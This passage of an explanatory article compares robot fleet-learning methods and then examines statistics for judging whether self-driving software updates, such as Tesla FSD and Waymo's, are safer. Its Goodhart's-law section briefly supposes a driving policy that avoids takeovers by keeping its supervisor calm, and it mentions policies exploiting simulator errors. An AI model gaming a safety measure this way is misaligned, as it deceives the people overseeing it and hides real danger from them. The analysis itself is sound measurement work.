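Training with four or eight robots made the policy worse. The paper suggests that small fleets collect too few kinds of success to cover the failures. The retrieval step also matters. With 16 robots, imitating all successes equally gave 64.2 per cent, which was also below the starting policy.

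These figures make the comparison with RECAP hard to interpret. RECAP had one round of training with 458 new attempts at phone packaging, while the 96 robots made 9,834. At the same rate per robot, four robots would make about 410 attempts. With four robots, Collective Experience Learning reached only 50.8 per cent, compared with RECAP's 75 per cent, although RECAP also reused 978 earlier attempts that included human corrections. The results show that the new method benefits from a large fleet, but not that it learns more from each attempt. AgiBot staff took part in both studies that found RECAP inferior, and both studies applied it to older Physical Intelligence models, π0.5 and π0, instead of π0.6*.

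Large fleets also break down more often. During the 96-robot run, which lasted just under seven hours excluding the lunch break, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. The causes included lost network connections, full memory and failing joints or batteries. The software restarts only the affected robot, so the fleet lost 1.3 per cent of its working time to faults. The team calculated that stopping everything for a five-minute restart after each fault would have reduced the number of attempts by 14 per cent, and that making every robot wait for the slowest before each update would have reduced it by 67 per cent.

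Restarting a robot carries its own risk. Remote servers send the robots movement commands, and a command calculated before a crash could arrive after the restart, when the arm is somewhere else. The system labels every message with the process that requested it and discards any whose process has ended.

### How the three systems differ

| | RECAP | Learning While Deploying | Collective Experience Learning |
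|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the reward | People label the outcome; software subtracts a point per step | People label the outcome; success earns 1 | People label the outcome; the label decides what to imitate |
| Who supplies corrections | Expert operators, in some attempts | Operators, when they see a need | Nobody after the initial training |
| What happens to failures | The policy trains on them, with weak actions tagged as negative | They lower the critic's estimates | They guide the search for useful successes, and the policy never imitates them |
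| When the policy changes | After each batch of attempts | While the robots work | While the robots work |

A failed attempt can include actions worth learning from. If a robot packs a phone perfectly and then knocks over the lid, RECAP can tag the packing as positive because the value function's estimate rose at that point. Collective Experience Learning doesn't imitate any part of a failed attempt, so it misses the good packing, but it also avoids the errors of a value function, which might credit the wrong action.

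### Corrections that are reliable in some directions

Collective Experience Learning avoids human corrections only in its later stage. To build the starting policy for phone packaging, operators had supervised those 978 earlier attempts and controlled the robot for 58 per cent of the recorded time. Adding robots did not always improve this supervised training. In stool assembly, success fell from 80 per cent with 8 robots to 63 per cent with 16, possibly because the operators could not keep up.

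Better use of each correction would reduce this effort. Zhao and colleagues found that a correction can include both precise and arbitrary movements. When operators guided a charger into a socket, their corrections were about three times as variable at one joint of the arm as at another. A robot that imitated every joint equally would copy movements that had no particular purpose.

Their method, BEE, leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust its actions. Another network predicts, for each joint, the correction that a person would make and how much such corrections vary. Training then limits the average of

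(distance from the predicted correction ÷ usual variation)²

over all the joints. Suppose the policy differs from the predicted correction by 3 degrees at two joints. If people usually vary by 1 degree at the first joint and 3 at the second, the first contributes 9 and the second only 1. The policy has to follow people closely where they agree, and is freer to search for something better where they do not.

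The team compared BEE with RLT, a similar method that treats all joints alike. Each success rate comes from 60 trials.

| Task | Starting policy | RLT | BEE | Human control during BEE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a charger | 90% | 58% | 100% | 12% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% | 17% |
| Align a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% | 65% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% | 27% |

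The charger and cloth results cover only the most delicate phase of each task. RLT reached 97 per cent with the charger when it had about three times as much data, so BEE's advantage there is mainly that it learns faster. A person still had to control the robot for most of the cloth-alignment training.

Another way to save effort is to let software decide when to ask for help. ThriftyDAgger, a 2021 method, reserves limited human attention for situations that are unfamiliar or risky. If one person looks after 20 robots, for example, each can have help for at most 5 per cent of the time. The software could rank situations by estimated risk and request help only with the riskiest. The danger is that a robot will underestimate a risk and not ask for help. An operator watching that robot might notice the mistake, but nobody can watch 20 robots closely.

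### What a success label leaves out

A label of success or failure reflects force, wear or mess only if the labelling rules mention them. Spilling coffee counts as a failure in the espresso task, as does moving the vase by more than 2 cm in the flower-arranging task. But the published rules for phone packaging set no limit on how hard the robot may press on the phone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

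Suppose a robot can fold a shirt in 60 seconds with a rough grip that tears one shirt in 50, or in 80 seconds with a gentle grip that tears none. If the labeller does not notice the tears, RECAP's reward gives the rough grip −3,000 and the gentle one −4,000. Counting a torn shirt as a failure may not be enough to reverse this. If the failure penalty, C, is 10,000, the tears lower the rough grip's average return by only 200 points, as much as four extra seconds of folding would. The gentle grip scores better only if C exceeds 50,000. The same penalty applies when an attempt runs out of time, the most common failure in RECAP's box task, so a developer who wants to penalise torn shirts more than slow work needs more than two labels.

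Labels can also be wrong, and in Collective Experience Learning one kind of error could reinforce itself. If an operator marks a failed attempt as a success, its last seconds will still resemble other failures of the same kind. A search for moments similar to those failures is therefore likely to retrieve the mislabelled attempt, and the policy will practise the mistake. The paper does not test whether this happens.

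### The people behind the robots

The 96 robots completed 24 attempts a minute, and people had to label every outcome and reset every scene. If this took one person a minute per attempt, it would occupy 24 people continuously. On average, only 65 robots were moving at any moment outside the lunch break. Faults caused little of the idle time, so resets and other pauses probably caused most of it.

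Vision-language reward models could do some of the labelling, but they would add their own errors. Resetting is harder to automate because it is a task in itself. A robot that has packed a phone would have to unpack it, put each item back in its rack and recover anything it had dropped. In three of the four BEE tasks, an operator also had to press a button to end each attempt when the robot had finished.

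The developers also chose the tasks, arranged the objects, wrote the instructions and decided what counted as success. All 96 robots worked at a single site. Tests on two more robots of the same model show that the skill does not depend on one particular machine, but they do not establish that a robot would improve in a home where the owner asks for something new, nobody labels the result and a failure can break something. RECAP's box task in a factory comes closest to ordinary work, but people supplied labels and corrections there too.

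### One update for every robot

When a fleet shares a policy, a mistake in training reaches every machine. Suppose an update raises the chance of dropping a glass from 1 to 3 per cent. One robot that handles 100 glasses a day would drop two more each day. A fleet of 96 would drop 192 more in the first day, before anyone had compared the two versions.

Frequent, fast updates leave less time to notice problems with a new policy. In Learning While Deploying, a new policy typically reached the robots 38 seconds after its release, and the published procedure sends one out every 50 training steps without testing it first. Quicker updates can also make the learning worse. Collective Experience Learning sends out a new policy every 500 steps, and shortening that interval to 100 lowered success at phone packaging from 87 to 75 per cent in the 16-robot test.

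The pooled data may favour some robots over others. In the 96-robot run, robots completed between 45 and 222 attempts each, and two failed most of the time while two others mostly succeeded. Because the policy imitates only successes, it learns least from the robots that fail most often. An update could therefore raise the fleet's average performance while making a few robots worse.

RECAP guards against errors that build up over time by starting each round of training from the original pretrained model, using all the data collected so far, instead of continuing from the latest version. Amin and colleagues found that this helped to prevent drift. A round can still go badly, as the temporary fall in box output showed.

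## How to tell whether an update made the machine safer

A new version of driving software should cause fewer deaths and serious injuries than the old one, but these are too rare to compare two versions within weeks or months. Developers therefore count more frequent events or test the software in simulation. Every measure leaves something out:

| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Miles per takeover | Dangers the supervisor missed, and the reason for each takeover |
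| Miles per critical intervention | Dangers the supervisor missed, and how the company decides what is critical |
| Crashes per mile, compared with human drivers | Near misses, and differences in roads, weather and reporting |
| Success in simulation | Anything the simulator lacks or gets wrong, including errors the policy has learned to exploit |

A takeover rate depends on the supervisor as well as the car. Suppose a car gets into ten uncomfortable situations and one dangerous one every 1,000 miles. A cautious test driver takes over in eight of the uncomfortable situations and in the dangerous one, an average of one takeover every 111 miles. An owner who has grown used to the car takes over in one of the ten uncomfortable situations and in 90% of the dangerous ones, an average of one takeover every 526 miles. The same software appears nearly five times better with the owner, even though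 the owner fails to take over in a tenth of the dangerous situations.

Counting only critical interventions excludes many takeovers for comfort or navigation, but someone has to judge whether each remaining takeover prevented a crash. A company can simulate what the car would have done without the driver, but the result depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. A takeover looks more critical if the other cars in the simulation never brake.

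Goodhart's law, which Knox and colleagues apply to driving rewards, holds that a proxy stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Takeovers, for example, would stop being a good measure of safety if a policy learned to avoid them by keeping its supervisor calm. Selecting between versions can distort a measure even if no version was trained to improve it. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions for 100,000 miles each, and the expected number of critical interventions is ten per version. The best result will typically be about five by chance. The company would believe it had halved the rate, when it had only picked the luckiest version. It would discover the mistake by testing that version again on new drives.

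### How many miles are enough

If a car averages r crashes per mile, its probability of driving n miles without a crash is e^(−r × n). This probability is 5 per cent when r × n is about 3. After n miles without a crash, the 95 per cent upper bound on the crash rate is therefore

upper bound = 3 ÷ n

Waymo cites national figures for 2022 of about 10.5 million vehicles in police-reported crashes and 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. To show that it is at least as safe as this average, a self-driving car needs to drive 3 ÷ 3.3, or about 0.9 million, miles without such a crash. The US death rate was about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024, so showing the same for deaths takes 250 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, it takes about 395 million miles.

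These distances assume an almost perfect record. If a car's true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, it would have to drive about 4.5 billion miles to have an even chance of proving it was better. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and the company still considered this too few to compare deaths separately.

Comparing two versions of the software is harder still, because the count starts again with each update. To have an even chance of detecting a difference at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a company needs roughly

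miles with each version = 1.96² × (old rate + new rate) ÷ (old rate − new rate)²

Waymo's cars are in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If an update reduced this by 20 per cent, to about 0.54, the company would need about 260 million miles with each version to detect the change, almost its entire driverless record. If the update halved the rate, about 34 million miles with each would be enough. Waymo combines all its software versions in its crash statistics, partly because each version alone would have too little data. The statistics can therefore show how the service compares with human drivers, but not whether the latest update helped.

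Robots that repeat a short task are much easier to test. To show that a robot drops a glass in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts, a developer needs 300 attempts without a drop. The 96 robots that packaged phones together made 24 attempts a minute, so a fleet at that pace could finish this test in about 13 minutes.

### The 25-fold claim

Tesla claims a 25-fold safety improvement for FSD version 15 and attributes it to a new vision encoder, the part of the network that interprets camera images. Faisal (2026) reports in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that Tesla has not published the rates behind the figure, and Nedelea reports that it has not published the driving conditions.

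Faisal cites an estimate by the news site Electrek that version 15 would go about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 miles for the previous version. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would go from six critical interventions a year to one in about four years. A test drive is too short to confirm this change. A group of owners would need to drive a combined 150,000 miles without a critical intervention to show that the rate was below one per 50,000 miles.

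Tesla could measure the rate of critical interventions quickly. Its customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with FSD in late April, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). If they all had version 15 and the estimate were right, they would record about 580 critical interventions a day. Outsiders cannot assess the claim because they lack Tesla's definition of "critical", the rate for each version, and details of the roads and drivers included in each rate. Version 15 went first to early-access users, on 21 November, with a wider release planned for December. Any difference between their rate and that of all owners of the older version could partly reflect who was supervising the car, not just the change in software.

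### Tesla's crash record

Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin up to mid-January 2026, according to Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, an article in Fortune. Whether this is four times the human rate depends on the baseline:

| Human baseline | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Robotaxi crashes compared with baseline |
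|---|---|---|
| Tesla's estimate for minor collisions, one per 229,000 miles | 3.5 | 4 times |
| Gioino's figure from NHTSA, one per 500,000 miles | 1.6 | 9 times |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes, 3.3 per million miles | 2.6 | 5 times |
| The same, adjusted for unreported crashes | 6.6 | 2 times |

The 500,000-mile figure is close to the national number of miles per crash, which is the wrong unit for judging one company's cars. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. Tesla estimated the 229,000-mile figure by taking the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars and applying it to a national rate for major collisions.

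Differences in reporting probably matter most. Of the five latest crashes in Gioino's article, two involved reversing into objects at 1 and 2 mph, which few people would report to the police. Both Tesla and Waymo cite an NHTSA estimate that 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage go unreported. The last row of the table allows for this by multiplying the police-reported rate by 2.5. At that higher rate, the probability of 14 or more crashes would be only about 1 per cent, so the record still looks poor. But 14 crashes are too few to measure how poor it is.

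Injury crashes would be a fairer comparison because people report a larger share of them. But by Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin would have only about 2.6 injury crashes in 800,000 miles, so even zero injury crashes over that distance would not quite be enough to show that a fleet was at least as safe as human drivers.

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the formula above, this record is compatible with one notable incident every 127,000 miles. NHTSA's reporting rules have no "notable" category. If those were all the unsupervised miles so far, humans supervised more than half of the earlier 800,000 miles and may have prevented some crashes.

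Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, was in eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h, and that the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. Calculating a crash rate from these counts would require the distance driven.

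Tesla reports that customers' cars using supervised FSD have one major collision per 5.3 million miles, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Tesla calculates the human figure by dividing all miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. That number includes vehicles with little damage. If Tesla counts only crashes that set off its own car's airbags or other restraints, the comparison favours Tesla. In Waymo's human benchmarks, a similar choice lowers the rate from 1.61 crashed vehicles per million miles, when any vehicle's airbag counts, to 1.06, when only the vehicle's own airbags count.

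Tesla considers it more direct to compare FSD with its own manually driven cars, because the same equipment records both. However, owners choose when to use FSD, and may drive themselves in bad weather or on difficult streets. The crash rate for supervised FSD also leaves out crashes the driver prevented, so it measures the car and driver together.

A changing mix of roads can also make software look better or worse. Suppose a car crashes 0.4 times per million miles in cities and 0.1 times on highways. If city driving rises from 36 to 42 per cent of the total, the overall crash rate rises by 9 per cent, although the car drives as before. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026) writes that Tesla's customers made this shift between the company's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. Motorhead also found 950 airbag crashes with Tesla's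 driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier. Crashes rose sharply on both types of road, so the shift to city driving cannot explain the whole increase. Growth in FSD use explains part of it, but Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the distance its driverless cars have covered in each city and a list of their crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. These are the rates per million miles up to June 2026:

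| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human rates come from police reports in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and adjusts the injury rate for crashes that people do not report. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The 95 per cent reduction in the last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

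The benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. A car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, which may explain part of the difference.

The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in older cars, which could make Waymo look safer by comparison. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo tested the effect of older cars over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than all drivers and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which could lower its injury count because there are fewer people to injure. But an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by at least as much as injury crashes. Waymo has not adjusted for time of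 day, and its cities have little snow.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, made its own comparison and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024, and Waymo did worse than human drivers only in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures for Austin, now based on 21 million miles, show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes, but they cover a later period and leave out crashes without injuries. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data for automated cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Even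 so, the institute and Waymo used different methods and definitions of a crash, and both found a large advantage for Waymo overall.

### What companies must report and what regulators are investigating

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out which crashes companies must report:

| Crash | Driverless system | Driver assistance, such as supervised FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
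| Vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report |
| Other property damage | Monthly, with exceptions for minor damage | No report |

NHTSA's reporting rules cover a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the driver took over just before impact. Companies do not have to report near misses or mileage. NHTSA describes the reports as an early warning of defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparison. It also warns on its crash data page that companies have sometimes confused driverless systems with driver assistance in their reports.

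Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold confidential business information. Gioino reports that Tesla is the only company to redact the details of all its crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports that in October 2026 Tesla confirmed its driver assistance was on when a car crossed a median and killed a man, but redacted other details. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe further cases from the redacted federal records. Readers can tell from such records that the system was on, but they may not be able to tell whether it caused the crash or which software version the car had.

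Repeated failures of the same kind can be enough for investigators to find a defect, even without a crash rate. NHTSA's October 2025 investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas began as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall. In six of the crashes under investigation, cars using FSD had entered junctions on a red light, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The agency also planned to examine how FSD behaves at railway crossings. Another investigation, opened in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, covers about 2.4 million Teslas.

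Two newer inquiries concern Tesla's robotaxis. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, it opened a petition about speeding in school zones, which is based on four reports, none involving a crash. A car can have a good average crash rate and still speed past schools, so an update needs tests for particular faults as well as an overall score.

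### Checks before release

Developers can replay recorded failures in a simulator to see whether a new version handles them better, but replaying only the old version's failures can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose the old and new versions each fail at a tenth of difficult junctions, with no relation between their failures. If the company replays 100 junctions where the old version failed, the new one will fail at only about ten. It will appear ten times better, although the two are equally good. Replaying junctions that the old version handled well would reveal where the new version fails instead. If Tesla's 25-fold figure came from replaying old failures, it could have the same flaw.

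Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the dangerous situation, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Such tests contain only human mistakes, so they cannot reveal new kinds of mistake that the software might make.

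Before each release, Waymo checks the new version against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and its operation. It also prepares a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to drive without a human. These checks can miss serious faults, as they did with the August 2025 release that led cars to pass stopped school buses.

A new version can also run alongside the active one without controlling the car, a method often called shadow mode. It receives the same live sensor data and plans its own actions. Developers can then look for places where the two versions disagree, or check whether the new version would have braked before a driver took over. This exposes the software to real roads without letting it cause a crash. But the test is open-loop, so other road users never react to what the new version would have done.

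In a staged release, a small part of the fleet gets the update first. If 1 per cent of Tesla's FSD driving used a new version, that version would cover about 290,000 miles a day. At one critical intervention per 50,000 miles, Tesla would expect about 40 in a week, so it would soon notice if the rate doubled. But at one major collision per 5.3 million miles, it would expect only one or two in a month, which is too few for it to detect a doubling.

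The first group to get the update should also be a random sample. Tesla's early-access users may be more experienced or more forgiving than other owners. Choosing the cars at random and leaving the rest on the old version for the same weeks would make the drivers, roads and weather similar in both groups.
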